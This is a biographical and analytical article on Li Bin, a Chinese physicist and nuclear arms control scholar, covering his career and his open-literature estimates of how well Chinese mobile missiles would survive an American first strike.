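# Li Bin: Career and Work of a Chinese Nuclear Arms Control Scholar

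## Physics training and the test-ban negotiations, 1981–2000

Li Bin, born in Wuhan in 1963, is a Chinese physicist who became an arms control scholar. He trained inside China's nuclear weapons establishment, advised the Chinese delegation in the last weeks of the 1996 negotiations on a nuclear test ban, and later became a professor of international relations at Tsinghua University in Beijing. He was also a senior fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research organisation in Washington. A former Chinese ambassador to South Korea and the founder of the car maker NIO share his name.

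Li was one of the few people in China who knew both the physics of nuclear weapons and the politics of limiting them. In *The Impact of Government Restructuring on Chinese Nuclear Arms Control and Nonproliferation*, Wen Hsu (1999) judged that only experts inside the nuclear establishment understood both well, and that this gave them influence over Chinese decisions. Li came from that group and later left it for academia.

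Arms control means agreed or unilateral limits on weapons and their use, along with ways to check compliance. This checking, called verification, may rely on seismometers, satellites or on-site inspectors. Physicists matter to arms control because governments hesitate to accept a limit that a rival could break unnoticed.

A first strike is an attack meant to destroy an opponent's nuclear weapons before the opponent can use them. A country has a retaliatory capability if it can strike back with weapons that survive such an attack, and deterrence depends on the attacker expecting that reply. A country with few weapons has little margin, because a first strike may destroy most of them and a missile defence may then stop some of the rest. China's policy of no first use, a pledge never to be the first to use nuclear weapons, makes survival matter even more, since a state that keeps the pledge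 lets its opponent strike first. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs still describes no first use as the country's policy.

### A doctorate on laser weapons

Li entered the Department of Technical Physics at Peking University in 1981. According to a Tsinghua University biography, he earned his bachelor's degree in 1985 and his master's in 1988, then joined the department's theoretical nuclear physics faculty. In 1990 he moved to the graduate school of the China Academy of Engineering Physics (CAEP), the organisation that designs China's nuclear weapons.

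Wang (2019), in *Controlled Exchanges*, explains how a weapons academy came to study arms control. Zhu Guangya, the technical leader of the Chinese bomb project, had dismissed the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 as a "big scam" because it banned atmospheric tests, which China still needed, but allowed underground ones. In 1986 the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping overruled the weapons managers and ended atmospheric testing. Zhu and his colleagues concluded that international politics could change their program at short notice, and they expected the United States to press for a total ban next.

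In April 1988 a weapons institute in Beijing helped to run a course on arms control, attended by eight Western and about fifty Chinese scholars, according to its Italian organisers, ISODARCO (1988). In September 1990 Zhu held a meeting to expand the staff for arms control studies. He also helped to establish "arms control physics" as a branch of applied physics with its own students. Li enrolled in 1990. The Nautilus Institute's *Li Bin* (2001), a biographical note from an American security research group, states that his purpose was to study arms control. The dates suggest that he may have been one of the students Zhu had in mind.

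His thesis dealt with powerful lasers as weapons against missiles and satellites, a topic that had worried Beijing for some years. Hsu traces the start of Chinese arms control research to the mid-1980s and the US Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for missile defences, some of them based in space. Chinese leaders feared an arms race that would divert the country from economic growth and weaken the deterrent value of its small nuclear force.

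Li examined the strategic consequences of deploying such lasers, the physical features of developing them in secret, and ways to verify limits on them. Lasers that could shoot down the few missiles left after a first strike would undercut retaliation, so a state might want to ban them. But high-powered lasers are also used in civilian research, such as fusion, so inspectors would need a way to tell a weapons program from civilian work. A laser meant to damage a distant missile needs a great deal of power and optics that can hold the beam on a moving target. Inspectors could verify a ban only if developing such a laser leaves signs that outsiders can detect, which a treaty could then specify.

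From 1991 to 1993, while a doctoral student, Li worked as an arms control assistant in the foreign affairs department of COSTIND, the Commission on Science, Technology and Industry for National Defense. The department handled arms control for the military side of the state. The government had created COSTIND in 1982 by merging three bodies and put it in charge of weapons from research to production. COSTIND controlled the nuclear weapons laboratories and coordinated their arms control research. Tsinghua University calls Li's post an internship, and the Nautilus Institute calls it part-time technical work.

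### The weapons institute and two years in America

Li received his doctorate in 1993 and joined the Institute of Applied Physics and Computational Mathematics (IAPCM) in Beijing, the part of CAEP that does the theory, modelling and simulation of nuclear warheads. Siegfried Hecker, then director of the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, visited IAPCM in 1994. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026), he recalls his surprise at how well its scientists knew the outside world. Several had studied or worked in the West.

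Within IAPCM, Li belonged to the Program for Science and National Security Studies, which the Nautilus Institute describes as the first group of Chinese scientists to work on arms control. The institute dates the Program to 1988, while Hsu gives 1989. Its task was to promote arms control research and build ties with other organisations in China and abroad. Li now turned from lasers to the test ban and joined a technical group under COSTIND that supported China's negotiators.

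A year later he went to the United States on a two-year fellowship from the Social Science Research Council and the MacArthur Foundation. He spent the first year, 1994–1995, in the Defense and Arms Control Studies Program at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. There he added training in international relations to his physics degrees and researched missile proliferation and missile defence. He spent the second year at Princeton's Center for Energy and Environmental Studies, where he worked on the test ban while the treaty was under negotiation in Geneva.

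### The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) bans all nuclear explosions. According to the CTBTO, which is preparing the treaty's verification system, the ban makes it hard for states to develop a first nuclear weapon or significantly improve an existing arsenal. Formal talks on the treaty opened at the disarmament conference in Geneva in January 1994.

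Negotiators first had to settle how small an explosion the treaty should forbid. A hydrogen bomb has two stages, and the first, a fission explosion called the "primary", sets off the second. Hu Side, a leader of IAPCM, had explained to American visitors in 1988 why a partial limit would achieve little. By Wang's account, Hu said that the primary was the main problem for designers and usually yielded less than 10 kilotons, the energy of 10,000 tons of TNT. A ban on anything above 10 kilotons would therefore still allow the important experiments, and even a one-kiloton limit would allow some. The decisive year in Geneva was 1995. UNIDIR's *Unfinished Business*, a United Nations history of the talks, records that France and Britain withdrew a proposal to exempt safety tests that year, and that the United States and France committed themselves to zero yield.

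Chinese scientists had also wanted to keep the option of nuclear explosions for civil purposes, but any such explosion can also provide knowledge useful for weapons. Wolfgang Panofsky, a Stanford physicist who led the American side in private talks with Chinese weapons scientists from 1988, argued that American and Soviet experience showed the idea to be a failure. China gave up the claim when it joined the treaty. Panofsky thought the private talks had probably helped persuade China to do so. One of the Chinese participants, He Zuoxiu, said he had changed his mind because of concern about radioactive pollution. Wang considers the question open without fuller access to Chinese archives.

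A test-ban monitoring network has to tell a small nuclear test from an earthquake or a mining blast, and it does this better with more data about a region, but the same data can expose secrets. In 1996, according to Nancy Prindle's *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (1998), American scientists proposed a joint study of seismic signals from mines in the United States and China. The institute that had run China's nuclear tests declined because it feared that the results might allow others to work out the yields of past explosions.

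China had a similar concern about on-site inspections. *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, a Stanford University report sympathetic to the Chinese delegation, lists the possible abuse of inspections and the treaty's entry into force as the two issues on which Beijing held firm to the end. China wanted the treaty to take full effect only once every state it considered able to test had joined, namely the five declared nuclear powers, India, Israel and Pakistan. According to the report, China decided to sign because it supported disarmament and needed a peaceful setting in which to develop its economy.

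After Washington moved towards a ban in 1992, Zhu and others persuaded the government to speed up a last series of tests. Hecker, drawing on a recent history by Hui Zhang of Harvard, counts seven tests in the series between 1992 and 1996, out of China's total of 46. The United States had carried out 1,054. The series gave China smaller, lighter warheads and designs less prone to accidental detonation. In 1994, a senior CAEP scientist had told Hecker that China would certainly sign the ban, but only after a few more tests. China carried out its last test on 29 July 1996 and announced a moratorium within hours.

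Li returned to IAPCM in the summer, and in late July, as the final round of talks began, China sent him to Geneva as a technical adviser. Its chief negotiator, Sha Zukang, had by his own account held the post since early 1995 (Sha 2014). The negotiations ended on 22 August, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Signature on Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, and in September the UN General Assembly approved the text by 158 votes to 3. China signed the treaty but, like the United States, has not ratified it.

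Li therefore spent about four weeks at the negotiations, in addition to his earlier work in the support group. None of his biographies credits him with a clause of the treaty or a change in China's position, and the argument over zero yield was largely over before he arrived.

Back in Beijing, Li set up and directed a division for the technical side of arms control. This was probably the Arms Control Physics Division, which Hsu dates to January 1997, with a research staff of eight. Li studied ways to verify the test ban and advised the government on carrying it out. He also helped run the Program for Science and National Security Studies, though his exact title is uncertain. Tsinghua University and the Carnegie Endowment's *Li Bin* give it as executive director, while the Nautilus Institute gave it as "executive deputy director" in 2001.

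### Laboratory exchanges and the Cox Report

During these years American and Chinese weapons scientists were in unusually close contact. In June 1990 a group from Los Alamos toured Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site, and other weapons facilities. In February 1994 senior Chinese officials and scientists visited the three American weapons laboratories and asked to see the Nevada Test Site in return, but the US Department of Energy refused.

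Li wrote about this episode decades later in a Brookings essay, *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States*. By his account, Washington had indicated it would host the Chinese scientists in Nevada and then went back on its word, and Chinese organisers have worried ever since that it might do so again. Hecker confirms the request and the refusal but does not mention a promise.

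In July 1994, a State Department official asked for a formal program, which became the U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program. Workshops began in 1996. American agencies supervised the contacts closely, and no money went to China. IAPCM's work included a project on tracing airborne radioactive material to its source, a technique for detecting secret nuclear tests. The largest joint effort was a June 1998 demonstration near Beijing of equipment for guarding and accounting for nuclear material. Li's division worked in the same field, but his biographies do not mention him taking part in the program.

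It collapsed within a year. A committee of the US House of Representatives under Christopher Cox had been investigating transfers of missile and space technology, and in October 1998 it widened its inquiry to the weapons laboratories. Its declassified report, released in May 1999, alleged that China had stolen classified information on the most advanced American thermonuclear weapons. Part of the evidence came from a Chinese informant who had approached the CIA in 1995 with documents containing details of the W88, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles.

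A US government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah, whose findings Hecker summarises, concluded that China had obtained classified warhead information by spying, including at least basic design information on the W88. The panel judged that this had probably sped up China's nuclear weapons work. It thought Chinese designers had more likely used the information to guide their own designs than to copy American ones. It advised against ending scientific contacts.

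The informant's documents surfaced before the program held its first workshop, so the workshops cannot have been their source. This does not rule out leaks during the looser visits of earlier years, but Hecker writes that nobody has ever proved the accusations of Chinese espionage at Los Alamos. *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program* (1999), a paper from the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, rejects the committee's suggestion that scientists had met without controls, and describes elaborate safeguards that were in place from the outset. Livermore was defending its own program, but Prindle had described the same supervision before the scandal broke.

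According to Li, the Cox Report "accused China of stealing" weapon designs, outraged Chinese scholars and ended the laboratory talks. It also made it harder for Chinese nuclear scientists to get American visas. He says later attempts to revive the program failed because Washington refused to acknowledge that the exchanges had benefited both sides. Hecker's account supports this. The Chinese general in charge wanted a letter stating that past cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial, but the Bush administration would agree only to say it had been legal. Li's essay does not discuss the Jeremiah panel's finding that spying had occurred.

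### The Institute of Science and Public Affairs

Li left IAPCM in 1999, the year of the Cox Report. His biographies give no reason for the move and do not connect it to the report. He founded the Institute of Science and Public Affairs at the China Youth College for Political Science to bring technical knowledge to questions of peace, security and development.

The Ploughshares Fund, an American foundation that supports work to reduce nuclear dangers, funded his research there. This departed from the practice of his seniors, as Zhu Guangya had declined to seek money from foreign foundations for Chinese arms control research. The Nautilus Institute's *Li Bin* (2000) lists the new institute's security topics as deep cuts in nuclear arsenals, no first use, missile defence and the Missile Technology Control Regime, an arrangement among supplier states to restrict missile exports. The new institute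 also ran training courses and worked closely with a nuclear policy program at Peking University, where Li had begun as a physics student. He stayed at the institute until the end of 2000, when he moved to Tsinghua.

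## Posts at Tsinghua, Carnegie and CISS

Li joined Tsinghua's Institute of International Studies. The Nautilus Institute listed him as an associate professor in 2001, and Tsinghua made him a full professor in 2002. He founded and directed the Arms Control Program at the Institute of International Studies, and supervised master's and doctoral students working on arms control and nonproliferation.

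Tsinghua suited the subject because by 2000 it had students with scientific training as well as students of politics. The Chinese government had turned the university into an engineering polytechnic in 1952, and Tsinghua built up a full range of other subjects only after China opened to the world in 1978. Unlike Li's group at IAPCM, the new program belonged to a civilian university, though at least one serving army officer took a doctorate there.

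### Teaching

Tsinghua University lists four courses that Li taught. He taught "Arms Control and International Security" and "Quantitative Analysis in International Politics" to graduate students, and "Science, Technology and International Security" to undergraduates. He also ran a seminar for first-year students on strategic weapons, chiefly long-range nuclear arms, and how to control them.

The quantitative course was closest to Li's own way of working. In his best-known technical paper, published in 2007, he estimates how well the United States could track Chinese mobile missiles, answering a political question largely with physics.

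He also organised lectures and summer schools that were open to the public. In 2001 and 2002 he helped prepare a United Nations study on disarmament and nonproliferation education. The UN invited him as an independent expert representing civil society. In 2002 Tsinghua's students voted him one of the university's twenty best professors, and the Ministry of Education later gave him an award for new academic talent.

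### Two books in Chinese

The National Defense Industry Press in Beijing published Li's textbook, *Arms Control Theories and Analysis*, in 2006, though the American Academy of Arts and Sciences dates it to 2007. It is the only one of his books in the Academy's two-sentence biography of him, and Carnegie lists it first among his works.

The other book, *Strategy and Security: A Technical View*, is a collection. Tsinghua lists it as one of his two books, while Carnegie more precisely calls him its co-editor. Both books date from his first decade at Tsinghua or earlier, since the university's biography listed them before he went to Carnegie.

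He also contributed to four multi-author books, two of them from Western publishers: *Nuclear Turning Point* (Brookings Institution Press) and *Transparency in Nuclear Warheads and Materials* (Oxford University Press). For the second, he wrote the chapter on China and nuclear transparency, meaning how much a state should reveal about its weapons.

### Students and co-authors

Li's publication list on the Tsinghua website goes up to 2010 and includes eleven co-authors from his years at the university. Nearly all the joint papers appeared in Chinese journals, while Li usually wrote his English articles alone. Foreign readers who know only those articles therefore miss much of what the program produced.

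Many of the joint papers are about American politics. Li wrote with Zhou Baogen about how party politics had shaped American arms control policy since the Cold War. He and Shen Liangyin examined American export controls as a case in which industrial lobbies had only limited influence on security policy. Liu Zhiwei and Li studied the cost of the planned American national missile defence and what it implied for deployment. In 2005 Zou Minghao and Li applied offence-defence theory to the modernisation of the American armed forces. According to this theory, war becomes more likely when attacking is easier than defending.

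Other papers are less closely related to nuclear weapons. Li wrote with Wang Haibin about China's energy security, and with Yang Xiao about how food security affects China's image abroad. In 2009, Li himself published a long article on the *Mozi*, an ancient Chinese text that condemns aggressive war, and how it can be used to study international relations.

The Union of Concerned Scientists (2009) confirms that Li supervised his co-author Nie Hongyi, which a joint paper alone would not prove. It reports that Nie, a People's Liberation Army officer with a master's degree from China's National Defense University, completed his doctorate under Li at Tsinghua in 2009. This American group of scientists was then translating Chinese writing on nuclear strategy that it judged credible, because Washington was about to review its own nuclear policy. Its selections included a 2008 article by Li and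 Nie on strategic stability between China and the United States.

Li and Nie identified three American moves. The United States had shifted submarines carrying about 1,000 nuclear warheads to the Pacific, which shortened the flight time to China and gave China's truck-mounted missiles less time to get away. It had also deployed missile defences and was developing space-based radar that could find mobile missiles. By then, China had fielded only about twenty of its new long-range mobile missiles.

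The two men nevertheless thought an American first strike inconceivable. They worried more that American leaders would overrate these advantages and try to use them to coerce China, which could cause a crisis. They argued that China could cheaply protect its retaliatory capability with camouflage, dummy missiles and devices that help warheads get past defences. They wanted talks with the United States to continue but were disappointed by how the Americans had conducted them. The program made it possible for a physicist and a serving officer to write openly about the weak points of their own country's deterrent.

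Before entering the field, Wu Riqiang earned two engineering degrees at the Harbin Institute of Technology and then worked from 2000 to 2006 for the China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation, where he was a missile designer, according to the Lowy Institute's *Wu Riqiang*. He then spent two years at Tsinghua as a visiting fellow and received a doctorate in political science there in 2012. Neither the Lowy Institute's profile nor the one by APLN, a network of Asia-Pacific nuclear policy experts, *WU Riqiang*, names his supervisor.

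Li and Wu published a newspaper article in 2009 on how militaries misread the technology for moving satellites between orbits, and a journal article with Dai Ying in 2010 on taboos and arms control. Wu taught at Renmin University, also in Beijing, from 2012 to 2023 and is now Li's colleague at Tsinghua, where he is a professor of international relations. They published together again in 2024, on the survival of Chinese missiles.

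Tong Zhao took a first degree in physics and a master's in international relations, both at Tsinghua. In 2007, while China was still outside the Missile Technology Control Regime, he and Li published a long article on whether the United States complied with it. He left for America in 2008 to take a doctorate at Georgia Tech. Georgia Tech's *Nunn School Distinguish Alumni Award Recipient Passion for Physics and International Security* describes his years at Tsinghua without mentioning a supervisor.

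Zhao later worked at Harvard and, from September 2014, at Carnegie's centre in Beijing. He is now a senior fellow at Carnegie in Washington, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Tong Zhao*. Many Chinese experts believe that the United States wants a missile defence large enough to cancel out China's deterrent. Zhao told Georgia Tech that he had followed the American debate closely and was convinced that this was not so. His view differs from that of Li and Nie, who had seen missile defence as part of an American attempt to tilt the nuclear balance.

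### The Carnegie Endowment, from 2011

In April 2010, before Li joined the Carnegie Endowment, Carnegie and Tsinghua's School of Humanities and Social Sciences set up the Carnegie–Tsinghua Center for Global Policy on the university's campus (Carnegie Endowment 2010). Carnegie was trying to turn itself from a Washington think tank into a global one, and already had offices in Moscow, Beirut and Brussels. The centre was meant to bring Chinese and American scholars together on common problems, including trade, climate change, North Korea and arms control.

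Its first director, Paul Haenle, had handled China policy on the White House staff under George W. Bush and Barack Obama. Yan Xuetong, the head of the institute where Li worked, became president of the management board. One of the first researchers, Lora Saalman, was already studying Chinese policy on nuclear weapons.

On 25 July 2011 the Carnegie Endowment (2011) announced that Li was joining as a senior associate, jointly in its Nuclear Policy and Asia Programs. In the announcement, George Perkovich, who directed the nuclear program, said that China was increasingly important, notably in its nuclear relations with the United States, and that Li brought years of experience as a nuclear expert from leading Chinese institutions. He expected Li to continue his research in the United States and Beijing. Li said it was an important moment for arms control, with challenges and opportunities in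 maintaining strategic stability.

It is less clear how the appointment fitted with his chair at Tsinghua. Carnegie's announcement described the professorship as a previous post, and in November 2013 Pugwash, an international organisation of scientists concerned with nuclear dangers, also called him a former Tsinghua professor. But the biography in *Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking*, the book he edited for Carnegie in 2016, states that he "is also" a professor at Tsinghua, so he held both posts at least by then. He may have taken leave from the university in the first years, or the early biographies may have described his Tsinghua post loosely. None of the biographies mentions a resignation or a new appointment.

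His title changed from senior associate to senior fellow sometime between that book and September 2018, when *Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement* (Acton, Li and Zhao, 2018) used the new one. Carnegie probably renamed its ranks rather than promoting him, because Zhao's title changed in the same way. Zhao joined as an "associate" in 2014 (Carnegie Endowment, *Tong Zhao Joins Carnegie–Tsinghua Center for Global Policy*, 2014) and was a "fellow" by 2018.

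Li's tie to the Beijing centre was looser than some biographies suggest. Carnegie consistently listed him under its two programs, and in 2018 it listed only Zhao as based at the centre. Li still had an obvious connection with the centre, because it was part of the Asia Program, to which he belonged, and he also taught at Tsinghua.

Carnegie gives no date for the end of Li's fellowship, but he left between early 2019 and April 2021. He still had the title in early 2019, when Zhao interviewed him for a podcast about the coming US-North Korea summit in Hanoi. By April 2021, *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability* (Perkovich, Levite and colleagues, 2021) listed him as a "former senior fellow". Its list of participants puts him on the Chinese team rather than Carnegie's, although he had held a Carnegie post for at least the first two years of the project. Carnegie now says that he is no longer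 there and is a professor at Tsinghua.

### CISS and the dialogue on AI

Li is also a non-resident fellow of the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), a research centre at Tsinghua that publishes on foreign and security policy and holds talks with foreign experts. Non-resident fellows are usually outside experts who advise a centre and lend it their name without working there full time. Li's main job is in Tsinghua's own Department of International Relations, while other non-resident fellows of CISS work mainly at a Shanghai institute or another Beijing university. CISS does not set out any duties for him.

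Its page on Li is also out of date. It still lists him as a senior fellow at the Carnegie–Tsinghua Center, but Carnegie listed him as a former senior fellow years ago, and Carnegie's China centre now has its office in Singapore.

Since October 2019, CISS and the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, have run a Track II dialogue on artificial intelligence and international security. Track II talks are unofficial, so retired officers and scholars can explore ideas without committing their governments.

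CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024) describes much of the work as an effort to agree on terms. The Chinese side had proposed 64 terms for a common glossary and the American side 42, and they had agreed on how to interpret 25. At the ninth round, in Munich in February 2024, they discussed the first six, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "human-machine interaction". A second group was to work through imagined military uses of AI to find where a crisis might start and how to contain it. By June 2026 the two institutions had held fourteen rounds.

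No published list shows that Li took part in the dialogue. The seventeen team members CISS named in 2024 include Wu Riqiang and Lu Chuanying, a Shanghai scholar who worked with Li on the 2021 Carnegie study, but not Li. He is also not among the five project members who wrote an essay (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) for *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, a collection that draws on the talks. The lists cannot rule him out, however, because CISS says a few important team members prefer to remain anonymous. Li's Brookings essay on strategic stability is separate work and is not evidence either way.

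### Journals and networks

Li has served on the boards of the international journals *Science & Global Security* (which publishes technical studies of arms control), the *Nonproliferation Review* and *China Security*. The more recent APLN profile names only the first two. In China, he has been a board member of the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association and of a China-US friendship association, as Pugwash's *Li Bin (China)* also notes.

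Much of his contact with foreign experts has come through Pugwash. He gave papers at its workshops in Seoul in 2001 on American missile defence and Chinese nuclear modernisation, in Beijing in 2002 on nuclear terrorism, and in Spain in 2003 on the consequences of a war in space. He also belongs to the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network (APLN), which has more than one hundred members from eighteen countries, including scholars and former ministers, diplomats and military leaders.

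## Calculating whether Chinese missiles would survive an attack

Most of Li's technical work deals with how many Chinese missiles would survive an American first strike, and whether those could get through to the United States. Neither government publishes the figures needed to answer this, so Li estimates them from public data and physics.

### Quantitative ambiguity

Li set out the problem in his paper for the 2001 Pugwash workshop in Seoul. The meeting opened two days after an American reconnaissance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan, as Boutwell notes in *Pugwash Workshop on East Asian Security*. An unsigned blog post, *Chinese Nuclear Deterrence* (2009), appears to reproduce Li's text.

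At that time outside experts estimated that China had about twenty missiles that could reach the United States, all in fixed silos. A first strike would probably destroy every silo that American intelligence had located. But China neither confirmed nor denied any estimate of its force, so Washington could not rule out that it had missed a few missiles. Li calls this quantitative ambiguity, in which a state keeps the number of its weapons secret so that an attacker cannot be sure of destroying them all. On this reasoning, deterrence depends mainly on the possible error in the American count and little on the total number of missiles.

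Li thought a few uncounted missiles would be enough to deter the United States. He argued that it had ended the Korean and Vietnam wars without winning them partly because each had caused tens of thousands of American casualties. A one-megaton warhead over a large city would cause many more. This threshold is lower than the one US defense secretary Robert McNamara set in the 1960s, when he defined assured destruction of the Soviet Union as killing at least a fifth of its people and destroying half its industry. If American leaders would accept heavier losses in a nuclear crisis than they did in Vietnam, China would need more surviving missiles than Li assumed.

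By 2007, Li believed that better American intelligence was gradually reducing the ambiguity. China was developing road-mobile missiles, and he set out to calculate how much their mobility would help them survive an attack.

### The weight of the DF-31

Li (2007) published the result as *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* in *Science & Global Security*. He did the research at Princeton's Program in Science and Global Security between July 2005 and April 2006, ten years after his first stay at the university. Frank von Hippel and Harold Feiveson of Princeton, David Wright of the Union of Concerned Scientists, and George Lewis of Cornell University commented on the article.

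Li took the DF-31, a long-range missile carried on a truck, as his example. He wanted to know whether it could use ordinary roads, since a missile that needs specially built roads can be moved to fewer places. Published figures for its mass ranged from 17,000 to 42,000 kilograms, so he made his own estimate from photographs.

Chinese regulations set the width of such trucks at 2.5 metres, which gave him a scale for the pictures. The missile came out at 1.8 metres in diameter, with a solid section 13.2 metres long. He compared it with the American Trident I, a submarine-launched missile of similar range that weighs 29,500 kilograms and measures 10.39 by 1.88 metres. If mass is proportional to volume, the DF-31 weighs

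29,500 × (13.2 × 1.8²) ÷ (10.39 × 1.88²) ≈ 34,400 kg.

To this he added 4,400 kilograms for the canister that holds the missile, assuming steel five millimetres thick, and 16,900 kilograms for the vehicle, based on commercial trucks and trailers of similar size. The total is 55,700 kilograms, just under the limit of about 56,100 in the Chinese road standard.

The loaded vehicle was therefore about as heavy as the standard permitted. The missile's range, roughly 8,000 kilometres, was near the minimum for an intercontinental missile. A larger missile could have carried a more powerful warhead farther, but it would have been too heavy for the roads. Li inferred that China may have given up some range and explosive yield to make the missile more likely to survive an attack.

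The match with the road limit is less exact than it looks. One more millimetre of steel in the canister would add almost 900 kilograms and put the vehicle over the limit. With the highest published figure for the missile, the total would exceed 63,000 kilograms. Li's estimate makes it plausible that the designers were planning for ordinary roads, but it cannot establish their reasons, and he worded the inference cautiously.

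### Dispersal and concealment

Li then considered two ways of using such missiles, assuming that China would have about twenty of them and no effective early-warning system for the next ten to fifteen years.

China could disperse its launchers in a crisis and keep them moving. An American warhead fired from a submarine 4,000 kilometres away would take 14 minutes to arrive. In that time a launcher travelling at 40 kilometres an hour could get about nine kilometres from where the Americans had last seen it. Li calculated that they would need eight warheads to cover the roads within that distance, or sixteen where the road network was dense. If the launcher travelled at 20 kilometres an hour, two to four warheads would be enough.

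Destroying all twenty launchers would thus take a few hundred warheads at most. Even if the launchers moved at 90 kilometres an hour, which Li considered technically challenging for such a vehicle, it would take no more than 1,600, and the United States had 1,632 warheads of a single type on its submarines. Li had chosen assumptions that favoured China, such as that the launchers were already moving when the Americans fired. He still found that China could not rely on a single missile surviving if the Americans knew where they all were. He concluded that mobility alone would not give China a credible deterrent.

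The alternative was to move a few missiles occasionally in peacetime and hide them at new sites. Even a large arsenal is of little use against a missile whose position is unknown. The warheads could stay in safe storage until needed, which would reduce the risk of accidents and theft. Li preferred this to dispersing missiles in a crisis, when clear weather might expose the launchers and their departure from base might look like preparation for an attack. Peacetime relocation also suited what he calls counter nuclear coercion, China's strategy of making nuclear threats against it unconvincing. That strategy required China to show that it could hide its missiles, but not to keep them on constant alert.

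Li described a Chinese exercise, reported by the news agency Xinhua, in which launchers went on patrol after a simulated nuclear attack. The published article omitted a "not" and so said that the missiles carried nuclear warheads from the start. *Errata* (2007), a correction from the publisher, Taylor & Francis, added the missing word. The missiles received their warheads only on the fifth day of the patrol. A copy on the journal's website still has the uncorrected sentence. Li thought the exercise began too late, because by then an attack would already have destroyed the missiles or made it pointless to move them.

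### Tracking from space

Concealment fails if the United States can follow a launcher to its new site. Cloud blocks the view of optical and infrared satellites, so the Pentagon was planning a system of radar satellites, with the first due in 2015. Li assumed that 21 of them would orbit at an altitude of about 1,000 kilometres. Radar waves reflected from an approaching or receding vehicle return at a slightly different frequency. The system could pick out moving trucks by filtering out everything that comes back unchanged. Each satellite could watch a given place for about 13 minutes before another took over.

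Li found several gaps in this coverage. Buildings, hills and trees would often block the satellite's view, and he put the chance of detection on a street lined with three-storey buildings at about one in four. A truck driving at right angles to the radar beam is neither approaching nor receding, so it disappears from the picture. This might last only a minute, but if it happened at a busy junction, it might be impossible to tell which truck the radar had been following.

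China could also cover the launcher so that it reflected less of the radar beam. A satellite would then have to be closer to detect it, so the United States would need more satellites for the same coverage. Li calculated that the number would rise from 21 to 50 if China cut the reflection to a fifth, and to 200 if China cut it to a fiftieth. The Pentagon had estimated $100 million per satellite for an earlier version of the system. At that price, 200 would cost $20 billion. Li judged that this competition did not favour the United States.

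The Americans therefore could not count on finding China's missiles, but China could not count on the missiles surviving if they were found. Li was less worried about the radar itself than about leaders in either country overestimating it. American leaders who trusted it might take risks in a crisis over Taiwan, and Chinese leaders who believed American claims about it might start moving their missiles with the warheads attached. He proposed talks between the two countries, beginning among unofficial experts because the Bush administration was reluctant to negotiate with China as a nuclear equal.

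A year later, in *An Investigation of China-U.S. Strategic Stability*, Li and Nie pointed out that it would be hard for China to know whether the radar was tracking its missiles and for the United States to know whether it had lost track of them. They feared that this would push China to stop keeping its weapons at low alert. They also argued that the American submarines recently moved to the Pacific would add to the threat of a first strike only if the United States could find the missiles.

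### The dispute over American intelligence

In 2006 two American scholars, Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, argued that the United States could already destroy all of China's long-range nuclear weapons. Li replied that they had assumed perfect American intelligence.

*Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, a 2014 article by Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green in the *Journal of Strategic Studies*, lists Li among the analysts who exaggerate how hard it is to find mobile missiles. Long and Green draw mainly on evidence from the Cold War. In the 1950s most experts at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, thought the United States could not locate Soviet air bases, but it was already doing so, partly by questioning more than 300,000 people who had returned from the Soviet Union. Later the US Navy used underwater microphones to direct its submarines towards Soviet ones, and followed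 some of them for entire patrols. The United States also invested heavily in intercepting signals to track Soviet mobile missiles.

This is a serious objection to Li's method, because he tested a single sensor. He mentioned that spies or intercepted communications might reveal a missile's location, but thought China could respond by moving it again. If the United States could combine several sources, it might use radio signals to find a launcher that the radar had missed. But the objection does not affect his calculations about the radar, and we cannot tell from the Soviet record how well American intelligence would do against China. Long and Green also take no position on whether an American first strike would have succeeded at any particular time.

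Li returned to the subject with his Tsinghua colleague Wu Riqiang in *U.S. strategy of damage limitation vis-à-vis China* (2024). They do not cite the 2014 article, but they agree with part of it, writing that the American ability to disarm China depends more on intelligence than on the number of warheads. They also report that the United States had still not deployed the space radar, although several military and intelligence organisations were working on a new version and might launch a prototype within about a year.

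Li and Wu are less hopeful about China's submarines. They cite a 2009 US Navy chart that shows the newer Chinese missile submarine as noisier than a Soviet one from the Cold War. To reach the open Pacific, the submarines must pass through straits where the United States and its allies can place sensors. Staying near China is safer, but even the newest submarine-launched missile, with a range of 9,700 kilometres, could barely reach the northwestern United States from waters near Qingdao. Li and Wu add that uncrewed American vessels using artificial intelligence are making it harder for the submarines to hide.

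### Missile defence and the radar in South Korea

The few missiles that survived a first strike would have to get past American defences. Missile defence and tracking are both forms of damage limitation, which reduces the harm an opponent's retaliation could do.

In 2001 the United States was considering 100 interceptors in Alaska. Li calculated that they could stop 50 warheads, assuming two interceptors for each, which was more than China's entire long-range force. The defence would also undo quantitative ambiguity, because an American president would have less reason to fear a handful of uncounted missiles if it could shoot them down. Li thought even a defence that worked badly could have this effect, because deterrence depends on what American leaders believe.

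*Chinese Nuclear Deterrence* compares the possible Chinese responses. Each had to work, be affordable and avoid alarming other countries, and some had to be visible to the Americans. Decoys did well because they were cheap and the planned sensors could not distinguish them from real warheads. Warheads that could dodge an interceptor might need new nuclear tests, which would make it harder for China to ratify the test ban.

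Li thought building more silos was a poor choice. Depending on how China based its missiles, it might need from a hundred to several thousand warheads to overwhelm the defence. But he warned that a build-up would appeal to people without technical training, because the idea was "so mathematically simple to understand and so certain to work".

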